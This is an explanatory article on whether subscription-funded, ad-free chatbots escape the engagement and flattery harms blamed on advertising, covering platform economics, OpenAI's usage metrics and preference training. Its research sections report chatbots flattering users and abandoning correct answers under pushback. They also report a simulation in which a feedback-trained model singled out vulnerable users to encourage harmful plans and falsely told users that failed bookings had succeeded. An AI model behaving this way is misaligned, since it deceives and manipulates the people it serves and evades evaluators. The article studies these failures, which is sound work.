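# Do Ad-Free AI Chatbots Avoid the Harms Blamed on Advertising? Subscriptions, Companion Apps and Engagement

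## What does the advertising explanation of platform harm predict for chatbots without ads?

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and ran no ads in it for the first three years, funding it with subscriptions and investors' money. The company announced its first test of ads on 16 January 2026, according to Goldman's *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (2026). Yet in late April 2025, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI withdrew an update within days because the answers had become "overly flattering or agreeable", as OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the updated model "too sycophantic and annoying", according to Goldman's *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (2025).

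Critics of social media usually blame advertising for products that play on people's weaknesses, because advertising pays platforms to hold attention. A chatbot that tells people what they want to hear looks like the same kind of product, and at least one did so without carrying ads. Ad-free chatbots therefore offer a test of the advertising explanation, though a messy one.

### The business-model hypothesis

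The business-model hypothesis holds that advertising revenue, by rewarding attention, is a main cause of the harms of online platforms. On this account, advertisers pay for views and clicks, so a platform earns more when people spend more time on it. The firm therefore measures time spent and return visits, and adjusts the product to increase both. Some of these changes improve the product. Past a certain point, though, it is easier to keep people on the platform by exploiting a weakness, such as outrage, vanity or a habit they would like to break, than by giving them something they will be glad of afterwards.

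Google's founders gave an early version of this explanation in an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998). One of their prototype's top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phone calls distract drivers, and they wrote that a search engine that sold phone ads would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They had also noticed that a major search engine did not return a large airline's homepage when people searched for the airline by name. The airline had bought an expensive ad tied to that query. Brin and Page expected ad-funded search to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Their warning is more about biased results than wasted time, and a biased search engine may even shorten visits by quickly sending users to the wrong shop.

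Recent proponents of the advertising explanation argue that ads reward companies for holding users' attention. *Claude is a space to think*, a February 2026 statement from Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would create "an incentive to optimize for engagement", meaning the time people spend and how often they return. Anthropic stood to gain from this argument, since it was advertising Claude that same month with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude", as Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* noted. Raffaele Ciriello, an academic with no chatbot to sell, makes much the same argument in the University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026). He says that advertising rewards engagement, and that the material that best holds attention is often misleading, emotionally charged or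 bad for people's health.

Altman used to talk like this too. At Harvard on 1 May 2024, he said that he hated ads, that they "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with the company's, that mixing them with AI was "uniquely unsettling", and that he saw them as a "last resort". Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026) has the fullest quotation but wrongly dates the event to October 2024. Harvard Magazine's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Speaks About AI at Harvard* covered the talk, held in the university's Memorial Church, and the video description on Start Here's *A fireside chat with Sam Altman OpenAI CEO at Harvard University* gives the same date and place. The error may come from eWeek's *OpenAI’s CFO Discusses Potential ChatGPT Ads While CEO Calls It ‘Last Resort’* (2024), a December article that called the talk "recent".

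Altman's exact worry about advertising is less clear than the quotations suggest. In a March 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, excerpted by Search Engine Journal, he said he liked that people who pay for ChatGPT know advertisers have not influenced the answers. Brin and Page had the same worry about bias, but a chatbot without ads could avoid that bias and still be designed to hold people's attention.

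### Where the chain could break

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models this chain mathematically, which makes its assumptions easier to see. A platform first chooses how addictive to make its service, *d*. A consumer sees *d*, decides whether to join, and then decides how much attention, *a*, to give the service. A higher *d* lowers her utility, *u*(*a*, *d*), but raises the value to her of one more minute. One function that behaves this way is *u* = *v*(*a* − *d*), where *v* rises with diminishing returns. The first *d* minutes only undo the harm, so she has to stay longer to get the same satisfaction.

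An ad-funded platform earns money from the user's attention, *a*. It therefore has a reason to raise *d*, the addictiveness of its design, and is limited mainly by the risk that she will refuse to join. A platform that charges a flat price earns nothing from extra minutes, and a higher *d* makes the service worth less to her when she decides whether to join, so it sets *d* to zero. This is the purest form of the business-model hypothesis, which predicts that changing the source of revenue eliminates addictive design.

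The result of zero addictiveness holds only if the price doesn't depend on how much attention the consumer gives. A monthly subscription only roughly meets this condition, because people who stop opening an app will eventually stop paying for it. Zero addictiveness also doesn't guarantee that users are better off. Ichihashi and Kim show that under certain conditions the consumer is better off when platforms compete for attention. The other services she could use instead are then more absorbing, so each platform has to offer her more to get her to join.

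*If It's Enraging, it is Engaging* (Bhargava, 2023) asks whether advertising revenue "necessarily" drives platforms to addictive design. In its model, some users spend more time as the design gets more aggressive, while others cut back or leave. The platform weighs the users it loses against the extra revenue from those who stay, and Bhargava concludes that platforms that depend on attention for revenue make their designs too addictive. But Bhargava assumes that the fee-charging rival is benign, fixing its addictiveness at zero and letting it choose only its price. The model can therefore show how such a firm would fare in competition, but not whether a firm that charges fees would actually avoid addictive design, which is the main question for chatbots without ads. Bhargava also cites a theoretical result that runs against the advertising explanation, in which pressure from advertisers does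 more than subscription fees to make platforms invest in content moderation.

A third model finds harm from advertising without relying on the attention chain. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) concludes that users are worse off under ads than under subscriptions. Naive users think targeted ads are more informative than they are, so they buy too much. This extra demand raises the price for everyone, including people who saw through the ads. The model holds each user's time on the platform constant, so it doesn't cover products that increase that time, and its conclusion doesn't show that advertising explains why a chatbot flatters its users.

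### Sycophancy, engagement-seeking and emotional dependence

People tend to run three complaints about chatbots together, and the advertising explanation fits them unequally well.

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. For example, a chatbot might call a user's plan visionary when the plan is to put their savings into a business with no customers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) also counts validating doubts and fuelling anger as sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines the term more narrowly, as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, but that definition includes a claim about the cause, which is disputed.

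Engagement-seeking is behaviour by a chatbot, or the product around it, that prolongs conversations or brings users back whether or not this helps them. For example, a user types that it is time for bed and the chatbot replies with a teasing question. A long conversation is not by itself evidence of engagement-seeking, because some problems take a long time to work through. Anthropic raises the opposite case, that the most useful exchange may be a short one that settles the matter.

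Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for comfort or company that the user finds hard to reduce or that displaces other relationships. For example, someone who used to call a friend after a bad day now opens an app instead, and has tried and failed to stop. Unlike sycophancy and engagement-seeking, which one can look for in the software, dependence is a condition of the person.

Flattery, long conversations and dependence often occur together, but they need not. Flattery can shorten a conversation if the user only wanted agreement and leaves after getting it. A chatbot could keep someone talking by arguing with them. A lonely person might come to depend on a chatbot that never flatters, because it is available at any hour.

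The advertising explanation applies most directly to engagement-seeking, because advertisers pay for users' time and return visits. It covers sycophancy only if flattery keeps people using the product, and emotional dependence only as a side effect of retaining users. A finding about one of the three should not be treated as a finding about the others.

### Three rival predictions

If advertising is a main cause of these behaviours, chatbots without ads should be largely free of them. Other causes could still produce an occasional flattering answer, so one from an ad-free chatbot would be little evidence against the hypothesis. But the hypothesis would be in serious doubt if ad-free chatbots were regularly flattering or clingy, on the scale that critics expect from ad-funded ones.

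A second possibility is that any pressure for growth is enough to produce these behaviours. A firm that sells subscriptions still has to turn free users into paying ones (conversion) and keep them from leaving (churn), and a product that people like and open every day helps with both. The behaviours should then appear under subscriptions as well, most visibly in engagement-seeking and in launch decisions based on usage figures. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI over its move into advertising, offers some support for this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, Hitzig thinks ads create "strong incentives to override its own rules", but also that OpenAI was already optimising for engagement and making the chatbot more flattering. If so, advertising would add to an existing pressure.

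The third candidate is the training method. Developers commonly finish a chatbot with preference training, which adjusts the model to give more of the answers that people, or a model of people's judgments, rate highly. If people tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them, the model will learn to agree, however the developer makes money. Sycophancy should then appear even in models that nobody earns money from. Ciriello points to one such model, Apertus, which is publicly funded, open-source and ad-free, and comes from Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre. A public model is a clean test only if its training did not use ratings or example answers from commercial chatbots, since it could pick up their habits that way. The training explanation is also narrower than the other two. It could explain why a model agrees too readily, but hardly why a chatbot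 app sends notifications urging users to return.

These explanations can all be partly true, perhaps each for a different behaviour. Finding sycophancy in a model that earns nobody any money would prove that sycophancy can occur without advertising. But no evidence from ad-free chatbots alone can show whether advertising makes it worse, because that requires a comparison with chatbots that carry ads.

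### Why the test is imperfect

Most people used ChatGPT for free even before it had ads. Around 5% of its users had a Plus or Pro subscription when OpenAI announced its ads, according to Analytics India Magazine, citing the news site The Information. Altman said OpenAI was introducing ads because many people want to use a lot of AI "and don't want to pay", according to Tom's Guide's *People want to use a lot of AI*. The flat-price platform in the economic models, where every user pays, is therefore a poor match for ChatGPT before ads.

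Investors covered the difference between revenue and costs. The Irish Times' *What do ads on ChatGPT tell us about the AI race?* put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $20 billion and its expected cumulative losses at $143 billion before it turns a profit around 2029. NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026) cites internal projections of a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026. A company with losses this large has to persuade investors that its audience will be very valuable later, and user growth is the obvious evidence to show them. It can therefore raise money on the strength of its users' attention before it sells any ads.

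Treating chatbots as a single ad-free group would also make the comparison wrong, because some of them carry ads. Forrester pointed out that Microsoft's Copilot had ads before ChatGPT did, and some companion apps, which firms sell mainly for friendship, romance or role-play, have them too.

The hardest problem is that firms may expect to sell ads later and design their products accordingly. *Advertising is an emergent property*, an essay on platform strategy, argues that successful platforms tend to avoid advertising at first, out of concern for users or the brand, and adopt it once they are large enough for prominence on them to be valuable. OpenAI fits this pattern. In December 2024 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told the *Financial Times* that the company was considering ads but had "no active plans", according to a *New York Times* essay that appeared in India as DT Next's *For whose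 sake*. In April 2025, the month of the flattering update, press reports citing internal documents described a plan to make money from free users through ads in 2026, according to The Keyword's *Sam Altman says OpenAI may explore ads in ChatGPT*.

A defender of the business-model hypothesis can therefore reply that OpenAI was building ChatGPT's audience in 2025 so that it could sell ads later. Revenue figures alone cannot refute this. But almost any start-up with a large free audience might sell ads one day, and if that possibility counts as advertising, no commercial chatbot could ever be evidence against the hypothesis. A better test than revenue is what a chatbot's training rewarded and which metrics its developer used to decide whether to release a new version.

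## How do ad-free chatbots make money, and why do they still count active users?

ChatGPT uses a freemium model, in which most people use a free version and a minority pay for a better one. Before ads arrived in February 2026, OpenAI earned nothing directly from free users' attention. It still tracked how often people came back, and it had commercial reasons other than ads to do so.

### From download to renewal

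Marketers describe freemium as a funnel because people drop out at every step. Someone downloads the free app, asks a few questions, finds the answers helpful and opens it again the next day. After some weeks she uses it enough to reach a limit, perhaps on the number of messages or on access to the best model, and she can either wait or pay. If she subscribes, a step called conversion, the company gets its first revenue from her, and it gets more each month until she cancels.

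The limit reduces the cost of serving free users and gives them a reason to pay. But it only affects people who already use the product a lot, so the company needs free users to form a routine before it can sell them anything. This order differs from Ichihashi and Kim's model, in which the consumer considers how addictive a service is before she joins, so a platform that charges a flat price gains nothing from addictive design. A freemium user decides whether to pay after weeks or months of free use, when any habit has already formed.

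ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, more than 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users on 27 February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). About one weekly user in eighteen had a consumer subscription. The research firm Sacra cites a statement by Adam Fry, OpenAI's consumer product lead, that ChatGPT had reached 1.2 billion weekly users by 2 November.

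A month later OpenAI said that it had passed 100 million paying subscribers, or about one in twelve weekly users. That total includes business plans, but February's did not, as Faisal (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. Adding February's business users to the consumer subscribers gives about 59 million, so growth since then was probably nearer 70% than the apparent 100%.

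The $20-a-month Plus plan brought in most of OpenAI's revenue for three years, according to The Information. The cheaper Go plan, which carries ads, costs $8 in the United States and around $5 in countries such as India. *An Eye on OpenAI*, by the PitchBook analyst Rolfes (2026), lists the Pro plan at $200 and the Team plan for businesses at $25.

At the start of 2026, OpenAI forecast that Go would grow about 36-fold during the year, to 112 million subscribers, while Plus would shrink by 80%, to about 9 million. These figures imply that about 45 million people were on Plus and 3 million on Go when the year began. Nearly all of ChatGPT's paying consumers were then on Plus, which has stayed free of ads.

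### What a subscriber is worth

A subscriber's lifetime value, the total profit a company can expect from her, is the monthly margin divided by monthly churn, the share of subscribers who cancel each month. Suppose, for illustration, that a subscriber pays $20 a month, her messages cost $8 a month in computing, and 10% of subscribers cancel each month. The margin is $12. The chance that she is still paying is 100% in the first month, 90% in the second, 81% in the third and so on, which adds up to an expected ten months of payments. Her lifetime value is therefore $120.

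| Illustrative subscriber | Computing per month | Monthly churn | Average stay | Lifetime value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $8.00 | 10% | 10 months | $120 |
| Less likely to cancel | $8.00 | 8% | 12.5 months | $150 |
| Less likely to cancel, but sends more messages | $10.40 | 8% | 12.5 months | $120 |
| Sends more messages, just as likely to cancel | $10.40 | 10% | 10 months | $96 |

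Cutting churn by two percentage points raises the subscriber's value by a quarter. But if each message costs two cents, 120 extra messages a month cancel out that gain. If those messages don't help keep the subscriber, the company ends up $24 worse off than before. Extra use costs the company money immediately and brings in revenue only if it makes people more likely to subscribe or renew.

The same arithmetic applies to free users. If another 1% of an audience of 900 million subscribed, that would add nine million subscribers, worth about $1.1 billion at $120 each. Rolfes estimates that serving ChatGPT's free users costs about $2.9 billion, or roughly $3 each, presumably per year. At that cost, serving free users for a year is worthwhile if one in forty eventually subscribes.

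OpenAI does not publish the figures needed to do this calculation properly, but Rolfes's estimates allow a rough version. He puts churn at 41% a year, or about 4.3% a month if the rate is steady, and the company's gross margin (the share of revenue left after computing costs) at 33%. A subscriber paying $20 a month would then contribute $6.60 a month after computing costs, or about $153 over the average subscription. The true figure is probably higher, because the company-wide margin also includes the cost of serving free users.

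Rolfes also estimates that OpenAI loses $40 to $50 a month on each paying user. He reaches that number by spreading the whole company's costs, including research, over 55 million subscribers, so it doesn't show that OpenAI would be better off without them. Losing one subscriber would save only the cost of the computing that person used.

All of this assumes that coming back more often makes people more likely to renew. Heavy users may cancel less because they need the product more, in which case nudging light users to open the app would raise costs without adding revenue. A company can find out with an A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to random groups of users and compares what they do, but the test has to run long enough to show who renews. Daily return visits can be measured much sooner, which makes them a tempting substitute.

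### Frequent visits, short conversations

A company that charges a flat price therefore has conflicting incentives. It wants people to come back often enough to subscribe and stay subscribed, but it does not want them to talk without limit. Its ideal customer might open the app every morning, get a quick answer and leave. A subscriber who never opens it is even cheaper to serve, whereas an ad-funded service earns nothing from someone who stays away. In the example, this subscriber would bring in the full $20 a month and would be worth more than the starting case as long as churn among such people stayed below about 17%.

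Companies that sell subscriptions are therefore likely to seek engagement through reminders, memory of past conversations and a personality that people want to return to. Stretching out a conversation makes less commercial sense for them, unless the long conversation is what creates the attachment. Under advertising, an extra message can itself bring in revenue.

Companies usually manage the conflict with usage caps, which let them encourage habitual use while limiting what the heaviest users cost. When OpenAI introduced ads, it let free users turn them off in exchange for fewer daily messages (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026, *Monetizing Intelligence*).

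OpenAI also limits costly features to expensive plans. In September 2026 it launched Dots, an assistant that works on tasks in the background, for Pro subscribers only. Altman said this was because Dots needed a lot of computing, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026). In December the company opened it to Plus subscribers at no extra charge and credited gains in efficiency. When computing gets cheaper, a company has less reason to limit use but just as much reason to bring people back. A flat-rate chatbot could therefore come to resemble an ad-funded one more closely as its costs fall, even if all its revenue still comes from subscriptions.

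Businesses that build OpenAI's models into their own software pay by the amount of text the models process, so more use means more revenue. In March 2026 this service was handling more than 15 billion tokens (short pieces of text) per minute, according to OpenAI (2026), and business customers of all kinds provided over 40% of the company's revenue.

Customers who pay by use can see the bill and switch to a cheaper supplier, which limits the supplier's incentive to make answers long-winded. That check fails when the customer also profits from long conversations, as a companion app may. Replika, an app that offers AI friends and partners, once ran on OpenAI's technology (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, "What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality", *New York Times*, 2025).

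### Why investors value people who don't pay

Standard pricing theory makes ChatGPT's years of free service without ads look odd. Ji and colleagues model a chatbot company with no competitors that offers plans of different quality. In their model, if the company improves the service for people who would pay little for it, customers on expensive plans are tempted to switch down, and the company has to lower the prices of those plans to keep them.

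The model measures how much a consumer values quality by a number θ between 0 and 1. What the company gains by improving her service, before computing costs, is

*v*(θ) = θ − (1 − *F*(θ)) / *f*(θ),

where *F*(θ) is the share of consumers who value quality less than she does and *f*(θ) is how densely consumers cluster around her valuation. The fraction represents the revenue lost through lower prices for everyone above her. If valuations are spread evenly, the expression becomes 2θ − 1. For someone at 0.3, the company could charge 0.3 for an extra unit of quality but would lose 0.7 elsewhere. Without ads it should therefore offer nothing useful to the half of consumers who value quality least.

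OpenAI did the opposite and served hundreds of millions of people for free. The model is static, so it leaves out free users who subscribe later, and it also leaves out investors who pay for growth. Both probably help explain OpenAI's choice.

Investors pay for a share of future profits, and a large audience gives a company several ways to earn them. It can later convert more free users into subscribers, raise prices, sell ads or use its popularity to win business customers. In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. That valuation was about $940 for each of the 905 million weekly users it averaged in the first quarter, when its annualized revenue was only about $25 per weekly user. Investors were therefore paying mostly for what they expected those users to bring in later.

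OpenAI encouraged investors to look at the company this way. Its announcement of the deal listed weekly users and subscribers, and said people spent four times as long on ChatGPT as on all other AI apps combined. It also called consumer use "the front door for enterprise usage", since people who use ChatGPT at home may want it at work. OpenAI had already begun its ads pilot, so the announcement is imperfect evidence of how an ad-free company behaves. But free users could lead to workplace sales even without ads, which gives a company that sells only subscriptions and business services a reason to want a huge free audience.

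Investors' money also makes computing costs less of a limit on free use. OpenAI spent $2.22 for every dollar it earned in the first quarter of 2026, according to Rolfes. A company that had to cover its own costs would soon need to restrict free use or charge for it, but one funded by investors can accept losses in order to grow.

A chatbot company can also reach a high valuation without the most users. Claude has a much smaller consumer audience than ChatGPT, but its maker, Anthropic, overtook OpenAI in May 2026 with a valuation of $965 billion because of its sales to businesses. Investors value active users when they expect those users to bring in revenue, and they may stop expecting that.

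### How OpenAI came to measure return visits

Counting users was not part of OpenAI's original culture. Nick Turley, who had worked at Dropbox and Instacart, joined in the summer of 2022 to help develop products that would make money, and later became head of ChatGPT. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. OpenAI later bought the company.

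Measuring how many people used the product was "controversial at the time", Turley said. OpenAI had been a research organisation, and its staff had judged their work by whether a demonstration impressed people. Turley recalled colleagues asking why it would matter whether anyone used the product. By April 2025, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure for the product team. This change took place over two years, all while ChatGPT was ad-free, so OpenAI did not need advertising revenue to adopt the kind of measurement that critics associate with advertising.

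How a company counts its users affects what it has reason to build. Most companies report monthly users, according to the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, while OpenAI's headline figure is weekly. Someone who asks one question on a Sunday adds as much to the weekly total as someone who talks to ChatGPT for four hours every night. A weekly target therefore gives a company a reason to attract more people, but no direct reason to make conversations longer. A daily target, such as the 5% increase in daily users that Turley sought in October 2025, gives it more reason to get people to come back every day.

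OpenAI had hoped to reach one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. It had 910 million early in 2026, according to The Information, which also reported that OpenAI's leaders were telling investors to expect 2.75 billion by 2030. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* puts ChatGPT's audience at 400 million in February 2025, so it had more than doubled but still missed the target.

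In April 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* also reported the missed target, along with several missed sales targets and a continuing problem with subscribers cancelling, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Ynetnews' *OpenAI misses growth targets as costs soar ahead of planned IPO* reported that shares in SoftBank, which owned 13% of OpenAI, fell 10% after the news. The missed sales targets may have worried SoftBank's shareholders more than the missed user target did. ChatGPT approached a billion weekly users in July, and by 31 August OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the figure at more than a billion.

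In December 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that the company would now judge itself mainly by "time-discounted revenue", the present value of the revenue it expects in future (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*). OpenAI was preparing to list on the stock market, and its annualised revenue had been stuck at about $50 billion for two months, 20% below its target (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

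According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, Brockman described weekly users as a proxy still one step away from revenue, but OpenAI still plans to increase their number. The new measure gives OpenAI little reason to care less about return visits, because future revenue depends on how long subscribers stay and, now that ChatGPT carries ads, on how often free users come back.

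### "Healthy engagement"

OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company wants to help users reach their goals and pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

This argument has some merit. People abandon most apps that do not help them, and a visit takes time and effort, so returning to an app is stronger evidence that it helps than a polite answer to a survey. OpenAI also had less reason than an ad-funded company to want visits for their own sake, since each one cost it money. Many people try a chatbot once out of curiosity, so the return rate is a sensible measure of whether it helps them.

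Return visits don't show whether people find a chatbot useful or feel compelled to use it. Two people might each open ChatGPT every evening for a month, one to practise Spanish before moving to Madrid and the other because she feels anxious when she doesn't. They would look the same in the usage figures. Renewals are only slightly better evidence, because people also pay for things they wish they could give up, and some forget to cancel.

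Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, saw people rely on the company's technology at vulnerable moments even before ChatGPT existed. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

To tell the two cases apart, a company would have to ask people whether they had tried to cut down, or check whether they got what they came for. It could also offer a random group of users an easy way to limit their own use and count how many took it. Return rates alone would not show the difference. If one update made ChatGPT better at explaining tax forms and another made lonely users uneasy when they were away from it, both could raise daily visits. An A/B test that counted only visits would then favour releasing both.

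## Does training on user approval make chatbots sycophantic whatever the revenue model?

Usage figures help a company decide which version of a chatbot to release. Human approval shapes the chatbot earlier, during training, when it learns which answers people like. Developers train chatbots this way whether they sell ads, sell subscriptions or give their models away.

### How preference training works

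A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. This base model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. Developers then train it on example conversations, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, and usually follow this with preference training. People read a question with two answers and pick the answer they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks by giving each answer a score, called the reward. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

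Reward models commonly rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into a probability:

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

P(A ≻ B) is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers to the same question, and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives 73%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

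Suppose a user states a popular myth as fact and asks for more detail. One answer agrees, another corrects the mistake, and raters pick the agreeable answer 55% of the time. Under the formula, the agreeable answer's score is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points.

Developers don't let a chatbot chase the score without limit, and penalise it for moving too far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this process. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard form of preference training.) In their version, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(βr), where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores, and then rescales the results to add up to one. With only two possible answers, this gives

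new odds of agreeing = old odds × (0.55/0.45)^β

where the odds are the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of correcting.

| Training pressure (β) | Agreed 50% of the time before | Agreed 20% before | Agreed 1% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 23% | 1% |
| 5 | 73% | 41% | 3% |
| 10 | 88% | 65% | 7% |
| 20 | 98% | 93% | 36% |

Training has turned a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the chatbot. Nearly half the raters wanted the correction, but the chatbot is trained only on their scores, and harder training pushes it further towards whichever answer scores higher.

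The same arithmetic can favour accuracy. If 55% of raters had picked the correction, a chatbot that initially corrected the user 50% of the time would do so 88% of the time at a β of 10. Preference training therefore amplifies whatever raters prefer, and it has less to amplify when the model rarely makes the mistake to begin with. When there are many possible answers, counting which kind of answer wins most comparisons can be misleading. Shapira and colleagues show that a few answers that raters overwhelmingly reject can outweigh a mild preference for agreement in most comparisons.

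### What raters reward

The earliest evidence comes from 2022, before ChatGPT had a paid version. Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions from users who introduced themselves as holding a particular view, for example on politics or philosophy. Large base models already tended to agree with the user, and preference training neither increased nor removed this tendency, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic had not yet released a chatbot to the public, so neither ads nor subscriptions can explain the result. The result is also evidence that preference training is not the only source of sycophancy.

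A year later Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They asked factual questions and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In another test, a user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer reduced accuracy by as much as 27%. All five assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it.

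To find out whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic used for training and had GPT-4 label the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer the rater picked. Raters also favored truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being picked by more than about six percentage points. The 55% in the example above is therefore realistic.

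The reward model used to train Claude 2 also favored agreement to some extent. On 266 common misconceptions, it scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure exaggerates the problem, because Sharma and colleagues had selected the persuasive answers from thousands of attempts, while the corrections were short and gave no reasons. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored it above the agreeable answer, though it still favored the agreeable answer 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

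Optimising for this reward model did not always make answers more sycophantic. When Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 answers and kept the one with the highest score, the chosen answers gave in to users' suggestions less often. During its training, however, Claude 2 increasingly gave biased praise and repeated users' errors.

Later work explains some of this inconsistency. Shapira and colleagues took a set of questions that each contained a user's mistake and used a language model to write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each one. They then scored the answers with publicly available reward models. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The effect of preference training therefore depends on the mix of questions, and on most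 of these it would have reduced sycophancy.

Some groups of raters also favour agreement more strongly than others. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, compared three collections of human ratings. In the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues had used, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which gathered ratings from five countries to study differences in values.

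Much of the gap came from cases in which the user was right and agreement was appropriate. When users made unfounded moral claims or misjudged a personal conflict, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the usual explanation, that raters simply like flattery, is too broad. However, they did not train chatbots on the three collections, and a model might still learn from many cases of deserved agreement that agreeing is rewarded.

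### Two habits with different origins

To investigate where sycophancy begins, Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished chatbots. When a prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B", every base model shifted towards B, and shifted further if the claim came from a professor than if it came from a stranger known to be unreliable. The base models had learned this deference from ordinary text, before anyone rated their answers.

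When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept a correct answer, but finished chatbots abandoned more than half of the answers they had held loosely and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. If the user also named a wrong alternative, the chatbots switched to it in 61–100% of cases.

Two of the model families, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, come from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that does not depend on their revenue. Both gave in to users, and OLMo 2 dropped all of its firmest answers when the user named an alternative. This is good evidence that a chatbot can become sycophantic without any pressure to make money. The test is imperfect because the institute's training data included material generated by OpenAI's models.

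Sycophancy can appear before a model is trained on preferences, which counts against the simplest training explanation. Tülu 3 gave in to users most readily after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, which then reduced the habit. In OLMo 2, the habit grew at each stage. Supervised fine-tuning may teach it because users who object in the example conversations are usually right, so a model that copies the assistant's replies learns to apologise. Yao and colleagues could not identify what in the training was responsible. They also tested mainly small models on multiple-choice questions, not the long personal conversations in which flattery may do the most harm.

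### When the user is also the rater

The raters in these collections often judge answers to someone else's question, while a thumbs-up inside a chatbot comes from the person who has just been told they are right. Shapira and colleagues expect such feedback to produce more sycophancy, because people who share a misconception tend to prefer the answer that confirms it, but they have not tested this.

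*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this in simulation. The researchers took a version of Meta's Llama 3 that already had safety training, let it talk to users played by other language models, and trained it repeatedly on the users' approval. In one scenario, where users wanted support for a harmful plan such as returning to drugs, the chatbot learned to encourage those who rewarded encouragement.

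Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the simulated users vulnerable in this way. The chatbot learned to recognise them from details in their background and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did so even when the background did not describe them as gullible. A company that looked only at average behaviour would probably have missed this, and scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely changed.

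Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some scenarios. But in one of them, a booking assistant that had learned to claim failed bookings had gone through switched to a subtler tactic, discouraging users from taking the trip.

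The study's obvious weakness is that Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. They reply that the result matters as long as a small minority of real people would do the same, which is plausible for someone who wants permission to drink. It is still unknown how often a company's real feedback contains enough such cases to have the same effect.

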